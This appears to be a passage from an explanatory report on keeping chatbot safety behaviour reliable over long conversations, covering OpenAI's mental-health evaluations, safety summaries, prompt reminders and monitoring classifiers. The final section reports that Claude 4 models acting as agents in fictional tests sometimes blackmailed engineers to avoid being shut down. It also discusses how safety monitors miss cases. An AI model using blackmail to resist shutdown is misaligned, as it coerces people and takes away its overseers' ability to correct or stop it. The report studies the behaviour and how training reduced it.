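| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The figures for real use are estimates from ChatGPT traffic, relative to the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The suicide figure also reflects safeguards outside the model. Clinicians judged replies to 507 to 677 difficult cases in each area and compared the new model with GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The automated tests measured the share of replies that met OpenAI's guidelines in more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area.

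In the automated test on psychosis and mania, unwanted replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while clinicians found a drop of 39%. The baselines differ, so the two drops are not directly comparable. But OpenAI used the same guidelines to train and score the model, and over-optimisation would produce such a gap.

Only one result addresses long conversations. OpenAI built a new test set from the real situations most likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed "over 95%" reliable as conversations got longer. The text of OpenAI's report does not define reliability or give the number of turns. If 95% is the chance that a whole conversation goes well, one in 20 of these difficult conversations fails. If it is the chance that each reply goes well, and failures are independent, 64% of conversations with 20 replies contain at least one failure.

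Even a low failure rate can affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

### Risk that emerges over time

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) dealt with a different failure, in which a request looks ordinary on its own but calls for more care because of something the user wrote earlier. In the crisis-line example, the right response is the same late in the chat as at the start, but the chatbot stops giving it. A chatbot that judged every message in isolation would handle the crisis-line case consistently and still miss the danger in these requests.

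OpenAI updated the model's training with advice from mental health experts and tested it on simulated high-risk situations. In long single conversations, the updated model gave the intended safe response 50% more often in cases of suicide and self-harm and 16% more often when the risk was harm to others. OpenAI's published update does not include the starting rates, so the 50% increase could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests were deliberately difficult, and they do not measure how often the model fails in everyday use.

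Signs of danger can also be spread over separate chats. For these cases, OpenAI has another model write a "safety summary", a short factual note about what the user said earlier. The note is then added to the later conversation. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks. In tests that spanned multiple conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm.

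The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. A false note in a summary could make the chatbot treat a harmless user as dangerous, and an omission could cause it to miss a real threat. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

### Training, reminders and monitoring

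Training on long conversations addresses the gap in the data directly and needs no extra software once the chatbot is in use, but it is expensive because somebody has to produce the conversations and judge replies late in them. In its reports, OpenAI does not describe the conversations it trained on or separate the effect of training from the effects of its other changes, so the reports are weak evidence for any particular training method.

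Reminders take fewer resources and suit written instructions best. Li and colleagues compared three methods at settings that lowered the model's accuracy on exam questions by about the same amount. Repeating the system prompt before user messages worked best late in a conversation, and forcing more attention onto it worked best early. A third method, which amplifies the system prompt's effect on the model's predictions, did very well in the first round but much less well afterwards. Repetition takes up space in the text the model can read. It can also restore only rules that somebody has written down, whereas a safety summary adds facts about the user.

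A separate monitor is less influenced by the habits that build up in a chatbot's replies, because it does not write them. OpenAI's classifiers automatically block some replies that break the company's rules, though OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that they sometimes rated content as less serious than it was. For threats of violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag conversations and trained staff who then read them in context. A flag is useless unless someone acts on it in time, and Steven Adler checked Allan Brooks's transcripts only after the conversation was over.

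Rare events make monitoring harder. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, that is 100. A detector that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages would find 99 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A team can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer messages, but it will then miss more real cases.

Monitors can also read a model's internal activity, as the Assistant Axis does. Anthropic has made this kind of monitoring a priority because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Such a monitor might detect a change before it appears in a reply. But it needs access to the model's internals, and a position on one axis is too crude to show by itself whether a reply is dangerous.

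### Would more preference training solve the problem?

Anthropic studied a different failure, in which Claude 4 models acting as agents in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat-based RLHF data with no use of software tools. In situations the training didn't cover, the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AI. A very long conversation could be another such gap, although the team did not test this.

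Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the tests, but this reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples by their scores from the preference model used for RLHF worked even less well. The team believes that the preference model was poor at evaluating unfamiliar situations. If so, collecting more preferences of the usual kind would not correct the problem.

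Training on replies that explained the ethical reasons for the good behaviour reduced the rate to about 3%. A small set of chats in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas did as well as a set 28 times larger that resembled the tests, and did better on a separate, broader audit. In other experiments, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

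Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that one model behaved much the same in realistic chat and agent tests whether it was trained on documents about well-behaved AI or about badly behaved AI. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand, so the fine-tuning examples do not fully determine what a model learns from them.

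More comparisons of single replies in short chats are therefore unlikely to make safety behaviour reliable in long ones, but more varied training might. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to existing safety exercises, and the model's behaviour as an agent improved faster, even though the exercises never required the tools. A developer could similarly put long conversation histories in front of existing safety prompts. A program could score how well the model follows written instructions, but scoring its replies to a user in crisis would depend on experts, and the clinicians who assessed GPT-5 disagreed about a quarter of the time.
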